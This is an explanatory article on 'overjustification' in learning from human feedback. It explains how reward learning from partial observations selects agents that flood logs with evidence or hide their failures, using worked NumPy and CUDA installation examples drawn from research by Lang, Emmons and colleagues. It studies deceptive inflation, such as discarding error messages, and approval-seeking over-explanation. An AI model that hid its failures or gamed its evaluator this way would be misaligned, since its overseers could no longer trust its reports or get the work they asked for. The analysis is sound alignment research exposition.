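# Overjustification in learning from human feedback: why models over-explain and why reward learning rewards it

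## How models are trained on human preferences, and where the word "overjustification" comes from

In machine learning, overjustification is a failure in which training on human approval produces a system that does its task less well but gives the person judging it better evidence of what it did right. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term with a simple example. A user asks an AI agent to install the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. The user judges the agent from a log of what the installation commands printed. By default, the NumPy installation prints a message only if it fails, so the absence of a message could mean that the agent installed the library or that it skipped the step. The agent can also add a "verbose" option to the command, which fills the log with details the user would rather not read.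 But if the user suspects that no message means a skipped step, the run with the longer log looks better. Training on this user's judgments then produces an agent that installs the same software but adds the unwanted details to the log.

Chatbots that explain and justify more than anyone asked for seem to resemble this agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Opus 5 reports that the model's responses are longer and more detailed than is desirable in some conversations about harm reduction. Such over-explanation might come from the same mechanism as the flooded log, or it might have a simpler cause, such as a preference for long texts among the people who judge them. Telling these apart requires knowing how training turns judgments into behaviour.

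### From choices to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using people's choices between answers, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but most people can say which of two they prefer. The developer starts with a language model that has already learned to continue text and, usually, to follow instructions. Researchers call this model a policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing what to do or say. For each prompt, the developer samples two outputs from the policy, and a human evaluator picks the better one.

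After collecting many such choices, the developer fits a second model to them, called the reward model. It takes a prompt and an output and returns a number, and the developer adjusts it until the outputs people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the policy more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. In the simplest version, no person looks at these new outputs. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls that version offline and contrasts it with an online one, in which the developer gathers more comparisons during training.

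A reward model is only reliable on outputs that resemble the ones people compared. If the policy drifts far from them, it can reach outputs that score well and that people would dislike. The usual training objective therefore includes a penalty for leaving the starting model:

average reward − λ × KL(policy, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each output the policy produces, one divides the policy's probability for it by the starting model's probability and takes the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms. For an output that has become twice as likely, the logarithm is ln 2, or about 0.69. With λ at 0.1, the penalty for that output is about 0.07 units of reward.

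The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the starting model, but it does not cancel a preference in the reward model. At the optimum of this objective, the odds between two outputs are their odds under the starting model multiplied by e^(gap/λ), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. With a gap of 0.2 and λ at 0.1, the multiplier is e², so the odds in favour of the higher-reward output rise about sevenfold. A reward model that scores visible proof of effort only slightly higher can therefore make it much more common in the policy's outputs.

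### What choice rates reveal

How much a set of choices tells the developer depends on how people choose. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model or as Boltzmann rationality, is

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × (G(A) − G(B))), with sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here G is the return, meaning how good the whole course of action is by the evaluator's own values. For an agent that works in steps, the return is the sum of the steps' values. The number β sets how consistent the evaluator is. The evaluator chooses almost at random when β is near zero and almost always picks the better option when β is high.

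If β = 1, answer A has a return of 3 and answer B has a return of 1, the difference is 2. Sigmoid(2) is about 0.88, so the evaluator picks A in about 88 per cent of comparisons. The developer sees only that percentage and recovers the difference by calculating ln(0.88/0.12), which is about 2. If the evaluator picks a third answer, C, over B in 73 per cent of comparisons, the developer can infer that C's return is about 1 above B's and therefore about 1 below A's, without anyone comparing A with C.

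The method depends on the evaluator being inconsistent. An evaluator who always picked the better answer would reveal the order of the three answers, but not how much better one is than another.

The absolute level of the returns can't be determined from choice rates, since returns of 3, 2 and 1 produce the same rates as returns of 103, 102 and 101. This doesn't matter for training, because the same policy is best under both sets of numbers. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2023, and Lang and colleagues restate, that the choice rates for every pair of possible courses of action determine the return up to one additive constant. With unlimited data and an evaluator who chooses in this way, RLHF optimizes for exactly what the evaluator values.

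Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people's choices do not follow a sigmoid. They treat the assumption that they do as optimistic, and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as those they derive from it. They do drop the assumption that the evaluator saw everything that happened.

### Variants, and what developers use now

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is one of several methods that change parts of this procedure. It does not use a separate reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes DPO and its descendants as taking gradient steps directly on preference data. Each step makes the chosen output more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model.

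A model judge is a language model that compares or scores responses in place of a person. It often works from a rubric, a list of written criteria specific to the prompt. In *RubricArmor* (2026), the judge marks each criterion as pass or fail and the reward is the fraction passed, so a response that meets six of eight criteria gets a reward of 0.75.

All of these are still in use, although the evidence is better for research than for commercial products. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) call RLHF the dominant approach to fitting language models to human preferences. They present rubrics as a way to make its reward more interpretable, since a single score doesn't show why an answer received it. Most of the rubric methods they tabulate train the policy with the reinforcement-learning algorithms proximal policy optimisation (PPO)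 or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and a few use DPO. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still covers the Bradley–Terry reward model and PPO with the KL penalty, as well as DPO and related methods.

*Rubricon* (2026), a recent example of the newer style, trained Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, on 1,204 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of health questions. It generated the rubrics automatically and used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model, as the grader.

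Companies publish less about their own training. Anthropic reports that after its initial training, Claude Opus 5 was trained further towards the values in a written constitution, and that paid workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection", among other tasks. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. So in 2026 a leading commercial model is still trained partly on comparisons between outputs. These sources don't show how much the comparisons count relative to the constitution and other sources of reward.

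### What the evaluator does not see

These variants differ in who judges and in how the judgment is used to train the policy, but none of them, by itself, gives the judge more information. A rubric judge like the one in *RubricArmor* sees the query, the response and the criterion. That is enough when the task is to write a paragraph, because the response is the whole product, but when the response reports on a search, calculation or installation done elsewhere, the judge sees only the report.

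This is a case of partial observation, in which the evaluator sees part of what happened and has to guess the rest. Lang and colleagues give the example of a ChatGPT user who gives an answer a thumbs-up without having seen the web pages the model read. Amodei and colleagues described an early case in 2017, in which people judged a simulated robot hand from one camera angle. The hand was meant to grasp a ball, but it learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it appeared to have grasped the ball.

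To model such an evaluator, Lang and colleagues add a belief to the choice model. On seeing a log, the evaluator considers the courses of events that could have produced it, gives each a probability, and takes the weighted average of their returns. This average is the apparent return of what happened. The evaluator chooses between two logs by the same sigmoid formula, with apparent returns in place of true ones. The developer, who assumes the evaluator sees everything that happened, runs the same backward calculation, but now recovers differences in apparent return and trains the policy on them.

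If two runs leave identical logs, the evaluator has no reason to prefer either and picks each half of the time. The inferred difference in reward is then zero, however much the runs actually differ. In the NumPy case, a successful silent installation and a skipped one leave the same log, so both must receive the same learned reward, and its size depends on how much the evaluator trusts silence. Only a long log distinguishes the successful run from the skipped one, so a sceptical evaluator, who may be right to be sceptical, ends up rewarding the long log.

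Switching to DPO does not help. Lang and colleagues show that if the human choices are based on partial observations, DPO also converges on a policy that maximizes apparent return.

The theorems of Lang and colleagues concern missing observations. An evaluator who can see the whole answer but lacks the time or knowledge to check it is in a loosely similar position. If the evaluator never read a page, we can treat that page as unobserved. That is harder to justify if the evaluator read the page carefully but could not judge it, so the theorems apply to that case only by analogy.

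### The psychological effect behind the name

The word "overjustification" comes from social psychology. The overjustification effect is the finding that expecting an external reward for an activity people already enjoy can weaken their interest in it. One explanation draws on Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their own motives partly from their circumstances, much as an onlooker would. A child who draws without a reward can conclude that she likes drawing, but if she draws for a prize, she has more justification than the activity needs (hence "over") and may conclude that she did it for the prize.

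Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested the idea in 1973 in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*. They picked 51 nursery-school children who had shown an interest in drawing with felt-tip pens during free play, and assigned them to three conditions. Some agreed to draw to win a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon. Others drew and then received the same certificate as a surprise. The rest neither expected nor received a reward. One to two weeks later, the researchers put the pens back in the classroom without offering a reward, and observers watched through a one-way mirror.

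The children who had been promised a certificate for drawing now spent about 9 per cent of their free-play time drawing with the pens, compared with about 17 per cent for children who received no certificate and about 18 per cent for those who received one as a surprise. Since the surprise group received the same certificate, the drop seems to come from drawing while expecting the award, not from receiving it.

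The sample was small, and psychologists still disagree about how general the effect is. Edward Deci had found a similar drop in 1971 among students he paid to solve puzzles and then stopped paying. In a 2001 meta-analysis, Judy Cameron and colleagues concluded that rewards can increase interest in tasks that people initially find dull. *The role of rewards in motivation*, a 2025 narrative review by Bardach and Murayama, still describes mixed results, with some studies finding that rewards help students' motivation and others finding that they undermine it.

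Lang and colleagues borrowed the name as "a nod to" this effect, which they describe as depending on external motivation to keep working at a task, citing a 1995 book by Deci and Flaste. They do not claim that a language model has an inner interest in its work which rewards could weaken. In their mathematics, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and training selects the rule with the highest apparent return. Lepper and his colleagues measured what the children did once the award was no longer offered, whereas the flooded log is what the reward itself selects for. The word "justification" also means something different in the two cases. The award gave the nursery-school children more reasons to draw than they needed, whereas the log gives the evaluator grounds for believing that the agent did its job. The psychologists' dispute about rewards therefore does not affect whether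 the argument about models is sound.

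## What overjustification is, and how it differs from informing and deceiving

An evaluator who sees only a log can rate an agent's work too high or too low, and Lang and colleagues measure the two errors separately. Let G be the true return of a course of action and G_obs its apparent return, the evaluator's estimate from the log. The overestimation error E+ and the underestimation error E- are

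E+ = max(0, G_obs − G)

E- = max(0, G − G_obs)

For a single course of action, at least one of them is always zero.

In the NumPy example, a silent, successful installation is worth 5 more to the user than skipping the step, and both leave the same log. Suppose a user who sees that log thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent installed NumPy. With the return for skipping set to 0, the log's apparent return is 0.5. If the agent did install NumPy, the true return is 5, so E- is 4.5. If it skipped the step, the true return is 0, so E+ is 0.5.

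The same policy can lead to different outcomes on different runs, so Lang and colleagues also average each error over the runs a policy produces. They write J for a policy's average true return and J_obs for its average apparent return. On every run, G_obs − G equals E+ − E-, so the averages obey

J_obs − J = average E+ − average E-

The table compares three policies for this user under these assumptions: half of all installations succeed, a failed installation is a loss of 1 for the user and always leaves an error message, and verbose output is a loss of 1 whenever the installation succeeds.

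| Policy | J | J_obs | Average E+ | Average E- |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Install silently | 2 | −0.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Install with verbose output | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The silent installation is the best of the three for the user, and it looks the worst.

### Four ways to change the evaluator's errors

A change of policy can raise or lower either error. Filan, in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, a podcast interview with one of the paper's authors, drew out examples from Emmons's childhood that make the possibilities easier to picture. A child whose parents have told him to clean the house can sweep debris under the couch, which raises E+. He could instead lift the couch and show them the dirt he left there, which would lower it. He can carry a broom past his parents so that they see he is working, which lowers E-, or clean while they are out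 and never mention it, which raises E-. (Emmons supplied the debris and the broom; the other two cases complete the set.)

Lang and colleagues call raising E+ "inflating" and lowering E- "justifying". They call raising either error in the evaluator's estimates "misleading" and lowering either one "informing", so inflating is a form of misleading and justifying is a form of informing.

An agent trained on approval has a reason to do only some of this. With J fixed, J_obs can rise only if average E+ rises or average E- falls. Inflating and justifying therefore win approval. Showing the parents the dirt loses approval, even though it would inform them as much as the broom does.

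### The two definitions

A policy exhibits overjustification relative to a reference policy if

- its average E- is lower than the reference policy's, and
- its J is lower than the reference policy's.

A policy exhibits deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if

- its average E+ is higher than the reference policy's, and
- its J_obs is higher than the reference policy's.

Lang and colleagues say that people typically prefer agents that inform them, so justifying is not a fault in itself. The "over" refers to the fall in J. In the table, switching from the silent to the verbose installation lowers average E- from 2.25 to 0 and J from 2 to 1.5, so the verbose policy overjustifies relative to the silent one. The switch involves no deceptive inflation, because average E+ is zero under both policies.

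The conditions for deceptive inflation are meant to formalize Park and colleagues' 2024 definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than the truth. The rise in E+ represents the false belief, and the rise in J_obs represents the other thing achieved. Lang and colleagues describe two patterns that would meet these conditions. An agent can do something harmful where the evaluator can't see it in order to do something impressive in view later, such as stealing money and then depositing it. An agent can also limit what the evaluator sees, by turning a camera or changing what a log records.

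They also describe two patterns of overjustification. An agent can choose a less effective action because the evaluator will see it, or it can use up something the evaluator values, such as time or attention, to provide information that isn't worth the loss.

The definition of overjustification ends with a condition on J, whereas that of deceptive inflation ends with a condition on J_obs, and this has some odd consequences. A policy can overjustify without looking better to the evaluator. If an agent spent so much effort on providing evidence that even the evaluator rated it lower, average E- and J would both fall and the definition would apply, although training on approval would not favour such a policy. The definition also doesn't require that the return was lost in providing evidence, so skipping NumPy meets it too. Emmons says the definition of deceptive inflation best matches ordinary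 intuitions when applied to policies produced by an optimisation process, and the same seems true of overjustification.

A single policy can also meet both definitions, because both average over many courses of action. For example, an agent might prove its successes at length on some runs and hide its failures on others.

### Why the comparison is with the best possible policy

Emmons and his co-authors tried their definitions on several thought experiments that they left out of the paper. In one, someone asks you for a name on page 79 of the phone book, and you can't answer. Your beliefs would be more accurate if an agent read the phone book to you. The question is whether an agent that does nothing is therefore deceiving you.

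E+ and E- concern only the return. If you don't care about the names in the phone book, not knowing them adds nothing to either error. But people are also ignorant of things they do care about, so the choice of reference policy matters. Almost any agent that gets on with its work leaves the evaluator worse informed than a policy devoted entirely to teaching would. Emmons et al. therefore compare with a truly optimal policy, meaning one with the highest possible J. The standard is then what the evaluator would know if the agent did the job as well as possible.

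A badly chosen reference can also hide overjustification. The verbose installation has a higher J than skipping NumPy (1.5 against 0), so relative to that reference it can't count as overjustification, however much it clutters the log. This can't happen when the reference is optimal, because every suboptimal policy then has a lower J than the reference and so meets the second condition.

The definitions as printed accept any reference policy, but the paper's main theorem and software examples use a true optimum. Emmons told Filan that he and his co-authors had considered offering the definition as a template that let readers choose the reference, but worried that people would misuse it because the choice changes the definition's meaning so much. He still thinks there is room for sensible alternatives.

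Filan raised two problems with using the optimal policy as the reference. First, that policy may itself leave the evaluator with some false impressions, and a trained agent can then create as many without counting as deceptive. Second, in doing the task superbly, the optimal policy may teach the evaluator things that are very hard to teach. A trained agent could then count as deceptive for failing to teach them, even though nobody could expect it to. Emmons answered the second problem by choosing a more modest reference policy, which helps the evaluator but has not learned such sophisticated teaching.

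Under the paper's theorem, approval training that misses the optimum produces deceptive inflation or overjustification, but Emmons believes this result fails when the trained policy is compared with an arbitrary reference instead of the optimum. A lemma in the paper's appendix shows that the trained policy must still exhibit at least one of these faults relative to the reference if the reference is truly better but looks worse. A developer could therefore compare a new model with an older one, provided there was some way to establish that the older one was really better. For an open-ended task such as answering a question, nobody knows the true optimum, so any verdict of overjustification depends on someone's judgment of what the best answer would have been.

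### Testing the definition on cases

The child with the broom is a straightforward case of overjustification. His parents are watching television in the living room, and he changes his route to pass through it whichever room he is cleaning. They would otherwise underestimate how much he is doing, so E- falls. J also falls, because the detour slows the cleaning and the parents would rather watch television than watch him. If they liked seeing him work and the detour took no extra time, J would not fall and he would only be justifying. In a later post about the paper, Lang and colleagues offer a variant in which a child vacuums whichever rooms the parents are in, which disturbs them without getting any more cleaning done.

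The paper illustrates overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and leave 45 for discussing what to do next. If the student instead spends the whole hour on last week's work, the advisor learns more about it, but the two have no time left to plan. Lang and colleagues call this more informative but a worse use of limited time.

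This case meets the definition only if the advisor would underestimate the week's work after hearing about it for 15 minutes, which they assume but don't state. If the advisor's estimate was already right, the other 45 minutes correct no error. J falls and E- stays at zero, so the student has wasted the advisor's time without overjustifying. If the short version made the work sound better than it was, the extra detail lowers E+, which is a third situation. Long explanations from a chatbot raise the same question, because we can't tell from length alone whether the reader underestimated the answer before the explanation.

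Filan suggested that overjustification would be hard where the evaluator can't see, since the agent would have no way to provide evidence. Emmons replied that a robot could wash the dishes in a room with no camera and then bring out a clean plate as evidence. The robot might drop the plate, and even if it didn't, the plate would be in the wrong place and the robot would have wasted time.

Suppose washed dishes are worth 10, and 70 per cent of robots that go into the kitchen wash them. An evaluator who knows only this gives a robot that did the washing an apparent return of 7, so E- is 3. If bringing out a plate takes time and risks breakages that reduce the robot's expected return by 0.4, its true return falls from 10 to 9.6 while its apparent return rises from 7 to 9.6. The initial underestimate comes from a lack of evidence about this robot, not from paranoia, since 70 per cent is the correct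 figure for robots in general. Emmons told Filan that a person can reason perfectly from what they observe and still not observe enough.

### Answers that are simply right or wrong

In their post, Lang and colleagues consider answers that can only be correct or wrong. A correct answer has a true return of 1 and a wrong one has 0. They assume that the evaluator is always certain, so the apparent return is also 1 or 0. J is then the share of answers that are correct, and J_obs is the share that the evaluator judges correct. E- is 1 when the evaluator judges a correct answer wrong and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of a false negative. The average of E+ is the probability of a false positive, a wrong answer that the evaluator accepts.

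Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are correct. The evaluator rejects 12 of the correct ones and accepts 5 of the 20 wrong ones. Average E- is 0.12 and average E+ is 0.05. J is 0.80 and J_obs is 0.73, since the evaluator accepts 68 correct answers and 5 wrong ones. The false-negative rate counts only the correct answers, so it is 12 out of 80, or 15 per cent. The rate is the better measure for comparing models, because average E- also falls when a model has fewer correct answers for the evaluator to reject.

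Now suppose further training makes the model more persuasive when it is right but also a little less accurate. It gets 76 answers right and the evaluator rejects only 2 of them, while still accepting 5 wrong ones. J has fallen to 0.76 and average E- has fallen to 0.02, but the evaluator now approves 79 answers, up from 73. This is overjustification without deceptive inflation, since average E+ has not changed.

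If training raises approval without changing accuracy, the false-positive rate must have risen, the false-negative rate must have fallen, or both. Lang and colleagues note that experiments by Wen and colleagues in 2024 showed a rise in false positives but no fall in false negatives. Lang and colleagues predicted that experiments with more models and a broader set of tasks, which had not yet been run, would eventually show a fall in false negatives too.

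Even a clear fall in false negatives would not establish overjustification. If accuracy is unchanged, so is J, and the model has only become better at convincing people of what is true. Scoring answers purely by correctness also ignores the effort of reading them, which is the main drawback of long answers. A page of unwanted reasons does not lower J as long as the final answer is right. To detect that kind of overjustification, an experimenter would have to measure the reader's effort.

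### No claim about the agent's mind

None of this requires the agent to intend anything or to have any idea of what the evaluator believes. Emmons told Filan that he and his co-authors aimed for a definition that doesn't refer to an agent's internal processes. If an agent happens to add the verbose option during training and receives better ratings, it will add the option more often, even if it has no representation of the user.

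The definitions depend on what the actual evaluator believes, not on what an ideally rational one would believe. Emmons gives the example of a robot that opens a refrigerator door in front of someone who, for some reason, concludes that the robot has cleaned the whole house. Calling this deception seems harsh, but Emmons argues that training would not normally favour opening the refrigerator. If opening it reliably won approval by creating a false belief, training would produce that behaviour, and the definition is meant to cover that kind of deception.

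Other researchers, such as Ward and colleagues (2023), include intention in their definition of deception. Lang and colleagues grant in their post that their own definition doesn't require intention, and defend it on the grounds that the end result is the same. Leaving out intention seems less controversial for overjustification, since the word is less accusatory. It also means that reading a model's reasoning can't settle whether the model overjustifies. A model might write that it is adding detail to reassure the reader, but if the reader already trusted the answer, the detail doesn't reduce any error.

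### Who pays for the evidence

Filan remarked that overjustification resembles costly signalling, an idea from economics in which someone visibly gives something up to demonstrate a quality that others can't observe directly. He also compared it to virtue signalling in the original sense, where people make sacrifices to demonstrate virtues they actually have. Emmons said that the idea had not consciously inspired the paper and that he was no expert on it, but that the two fields had probably converged on the same phenomenon.

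He did see a difference in who bears the burden. In the economic case, the person sending the signal bears it. In overjustification, the human does, having wanted a short log or an undisturbed evening. The agent gains because its reward is the human's estimate. The training algorithm maximizes only J_obs, and the agent has done better by that measure, though one could say it also loses because it fails at what its designers built it to do.

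Emmons's description needs one qualification, because a drawback that the evaluator can see reduces the apparent return too. The NumPy user dislikes the long log and marks it down by 1, and the verbose policy's J_obs of 1.5 already includes that deduction. The user still prefers the long log because proof of success raises their estimate more than the clutter lowers it. If the log became annoying enough, the user would stop preferring it, and the agent would stop producing it. A drawback that the evaluator can't see has no such limit, so parents who notice the broom but not the longer route will keep rewarding the detour, however long it gets.

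Overjustification also differs from standard signalling in what makes the evidence believable. In signalling theory, a signal is credible because sending it would be too burdensome for someone who lacked the quality. A verbose log would convince the user even if it took no effort to produce, because in Lang and colleagues' model an agent that skipped the installation cannot produce one. Lang and colleagues assume a fixed connection between what happens and what the evaluator observes, and they don't consider agents that report falsely on their own work.

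### How bad is it?

By definition, an overjustifying agent does worse than it could by the evaluator's own values. Filan was still inclined to welcome it, because if he were worried about AI systems doing things wrong and were thinking about how to design the next ones, he would quite like a robot that made an effort to keep him informed. He asked Emmons how worried he should be about overjustification.

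Emmons was not sure that anyone should worry about overjustification in itself, and he would not necessarily call it a new danger. He sees it as exposing a trade-off between having the task done well and knowing what is going on, both of which people want. Overjustification is also the counterpart of deception. Training on approval gives an agent an incentive to make its work look better than it is, but also an incentive to correct the evaluator when the work is better than it looks. Emmons called the second incentive a "force for good".

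Filan then proposed that overjustification results from the need to guard against deception. The evaluator gives some probability to the agent having skipped the work or hidden something, so the agent has to spend effort ruling that out. This effort would be unnecessary if nobody had reason to worry about deception. Emmons agreed that overjustification can be seen this way, and withdrew the word "paranoid" because the evaluator's caution may be rational. He added that some of the effort helps the agent learn, since an agent that acts where people can't see may have to show them what it did before they can give it correct feedback.

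The two men disagree mainly about how to describe the facts. The tax reading fits the NumPy case well, because that user distrusts silence. It fits the doctoral student's case less well, since an advisor may underestimate a week's work because it was complicated, without distrusting the student.

Whether an agent overjustifies also depends on what J includes. If the NumPy user values a record she can check, perhaps to decide how far to trust the agent next time, then that value is part of the return. The verbose installation might then be the optimal policy, in which case it would not be overjustification. The benefit Filan has in mind goes mainly to the people who will design later systems, and a J that covers a single installation leaves it out. One can therefore accept that an agent overjustifies and still think the benefit is worth the loss in J.

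The comparison with an audit is limited, though, because the incentive Emmons describes is only to inform people about what an agent is doing well. An agent that reveals its own faults lowers E+, and if its work is otherwise the same, that lowers J_obs by the same amount. Training on approval therefore doesn't encourage agents to reveal their faults. An overseer could have a detailed log of every successful installation and still not know what else the agent did.

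## Why training on appearances selects overjustification

An agent trained to win approval benefits from correcting an evaluator who underrates its work, but that doesn't prove it will sacrifice part of the work to do so. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent whose training did not find the best policy must exhibit overjustification, deceptive inflation or both. The proof is only a few lines long, and most of the possible objections are to its premises.

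### How apparent return becomes the objective

The evaluator chooses between logs by their apparent returns, but the learner, meaning the algorithm that fits the reward model, assumes that the choices reflect true returns. For two runs, A and B, it therefore recovers the wrong difference from the choice rates:

(1/β) × ln(P(A preferred to B) / P(B preferred to A)) = G_obs(A) − G_obs(B)

By comparing every other run with B, the learner obtains each run's apparent return up to the same constant. An algorithm that maximizes the average of this learned return therefore maximizes J_obs.

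J_obs averages true returns over the courses of events that the evaluator believes took place. A policy can therefore raise it by changing either what happens or what the evaluator believes happened. Emmons explained to Filan that, in a world where each action always has the same result, RLHF ranks all possible runs by how good people think they are and picks the top one. If the agent does something excellent that nobody can ever see, that run never reaches the top.

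The derivation assumes unlimited comparisons, because the learner has to know the exact choice rates. Real developers have a limited sample, so a reward model fitted to it will also contain sampling errors. More comparisons would shrink those errors, but the learned reward would still settle on apparent return rather than true return.

A stronger assumption is that training finds a policy that is exactly optimal for J_obs. Emmons told Filan that he and his co-authors had not analysed how training would reach such a policy, or how to make suboptimal policies as good as possible. Developers also deliberately limit optimisation by penalising the policy for moving away from the starting model.

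The derivation also requires deterministic observations: the same events must always produce the same log. Different events can still produce identical logs, and the agent's actions can still have random results. Without this condition, the learner doesn't recover apparent return exactly. As an invented example, suppose β = 1 and a logging fault makes run A look worth 4 half of the time and 0 otherwise, while run B always looks worth 1. The evaluator picks A in about 95 per cent of comparisons when it looks worth 4 and 27 per cent when it looks worth 0, or 61 per cent overall. The learner infers a difference of ln(0.61/0.39), or about 0.45, although A's average apparent return is 1 higher than B's. Training then optimizes something other than J_obs, and the theorem doesn't cover the result. This isn't reassuring, because the learned reward still depends only on what the evaluator saw.

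### The theorem and its proof

The theorem compares a policy π*, which maximizes J but not J_obs, with a policy π_obs, which maximizes J_obs but not J. If observations are deterministic, π_obs must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

By these conditions, π_obs looks better than π* and is worse:

J_obs(π_obs) > J_obs(π*) and J(π_obs) < J(π*)

The gap J_obs − J is therefore larger for π_obs than for π*. For any policy, this gap equals average E+ minus average E-. Writing E+(π) and E-(π) for a policy's average errors and rearranging the terms gives

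[E+(π_obs) − E+(π*)] + [E-(π*) − E-(π_obs)] > 0

Because the two brackets have a positive sum, at least one must be positive. If the first bracket is positive, average E+ is higher under π_obs, and since J_obs is higher too, π_obs exhibits deceptive inflation. If the second bracket is positive, average E- is lower under π_obs, and since J is lower too, π_obs exhibits overjustification.

The appendix restates the theorem without the condition that π* is not also optimal for J_obs, but the proof needs that condition. Suppose that NumPy always installs successfully and the user takes every silent log as a sign of success. Installing quietly and skipping the step then both look worth 5, and nothing looks better. Training could therefore select skipping, which is worth 0 to the user. Skipping raises average E+ from 0 to 5 but does not raise J_obs, so it is not deceptive inflation as defined. It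 also leaves average E- at zero, so it is not overjustification either. Such ties can easily occur, because any two policies that always leave the same logs are tied.

The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions once we assume that the policy that looks best is not actually the best one. It doesn't establish how often that assumption holds, which fault to expect, or how much the evaluator loses.

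On the other hand, the result applies well beyond RLHF. Filan suggested that the same trade-off would arise if people simply picked whichever option looked best to them, without any agent trying to look good. Emmons thought the mathematics would still hold, though he wanted to check. The lemma behind the theorem confirms this, since it doesn't depend on how either policy came about.

### How much trust the NumPy user needs

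The NumPy example shows how the two objectives diverge. Let t be the user's trust in silence, the probability they assign to a successful installation when the log contains no message about NumPy. As before, half of all installations succeed, a success is worth 5, a visible failure loses 1, and verbose output subtracts 1 from the value of a success. The figures below follow from Lang and colleagues' formulas but omit a constant reward for installing Python, which every policy here receives.

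A silent log has an apparent return of 5t, so the three policies look like this to the user:

- Stopping after Python: 5t
- Installing quietly: 0.5 × 5t − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5t − 0.5
- Installing with verbose output: 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5

| Trust in silence | Stop | Install quietly | Install verbosely | Policy that training selects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 1.5 | Verbose |
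| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | Tie between stopping and verbose |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | Stop |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 | Stop |
| True return | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | |

Stopping looks better than verbose installation when 5t exceeds 1.5, which happens when trust (t) is above 0.3. The user then gets an agent that doesn't install NumPy. When trust is below 0.3, the user gets an agent that overjustifies.

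Quiet installation is the best policy, but stopping looks better by 2.5t + 0.5, which is positive at every level of trust t. A user with complete trust would correctly value quiet installation at 2 but would value stopping at 5. A successful quiet installation leaves the same log as stopping, while a failed one leaves an error message. Stopping never leaves an error message, so it always benefits from the user's trust. It looks better at any success probability p below 1, since the difference is then (1 − p)(5t + 1).

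In this example, a sceptical user gets a true return of 1.5, only 0.5 below the best possible, whereas a user whose trust is above the threshold gets 0. The threshold also depends on the task. It equals (p(6 − r) − 1)/5, where p is the probability of success and r is the user's dislike of verbose output. With r at 1, raising p to 0.9 raises the threshold to 0.7, because an agent that is likely to succeed gains more by proving that it succeeded.

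Training favors verbose installation even if it stops short of the optimum. At a trust of 0.1, verbose installation looks better than quiet installation by 1.75. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, weighted at λ = 1, training would multiply the odds of verbose over quiet installation by e^1.75, or almost six.

These results assume that people's choices follow a sigmoid. Filan found it strange to infer exactly how much people prefer one thing to another from how often they choose wrongly, although he thought that asking them to compare gambles could provide the same information under weaker assumptions. But changing the choice model need not help. Lang and colleagues construct a case with three actions in which no pattern of choices leads to the right policy. The best action usually leaves the same log as one worse action, and occasionally leaves the log that the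 other worse action always leaves. Whichever log the learner values more, one of the worse actions produces it more reliably than the best action does.

The NumPy example has nearly the same structure. Stopping beats quiet installation as long as the user's choices lead the learner to value a silent log above an error message, whatever formula describes those choices.

### Doing the wrong thing in full view

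The NumPy agent at least shows something useful that it did. In another example by Lang and colleagues, an agent installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on the card. The log shows a successful CUDA installation, and it also shows a failed one unless the agent has set the command to discard error messages. So if the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either didn't try to install it or tried, failed and hid the failure.

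For this user, a success is worth 10, a failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and not trying 0, again leaving out a constant reward for the first installation. Let s be the user's suspicion, the probability they give to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA. Such a log then has an apparent return of −6s.

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the best policy is to try installing it with normal logging, which is worth 2.5. Trying it while discarding the error messages is worth only 2 but appears to be worth 5 − 3s. This is more than 2.5 when s is below 5/6, so all but very suspicious users get an agent that hides its failures, which is deceptive inflation. If s is above 5/6, training selects the best policy.

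Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only 10 per cent of the time. Trying it loses 3.5 on average (0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5), so the agent should stop after the drivers. With a suspicion of 0.9, however, stopping looks like a loss of 5.4, because the user suspects that the agent tried and hid the failure. Trying CUDA with normal logging looks like its true loss of 3.5, and trying it with hidden errors looks slightly worse. Training therefore selects an open attempt at an installation that will probably fail. The agent makes the attempt only to show that it isn't making one secretly, which Lang and colleagues call "quintessential overjustification".

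Stopping would not be selected at any level of suspicion, because hiding errors always looks better. It is just as silent when CUDA fails, and it occasionally produces a visible success. A less suspicious user gets the agent that hides errors, which loses them 4.4 on average.

The agent that tries CUDA in the open has switched to a worse course of action, which the user can judge correctly. The user's opinion of stopping is still too low. So overjustification in the formal sense can consist entirely of avoiding suspicion.

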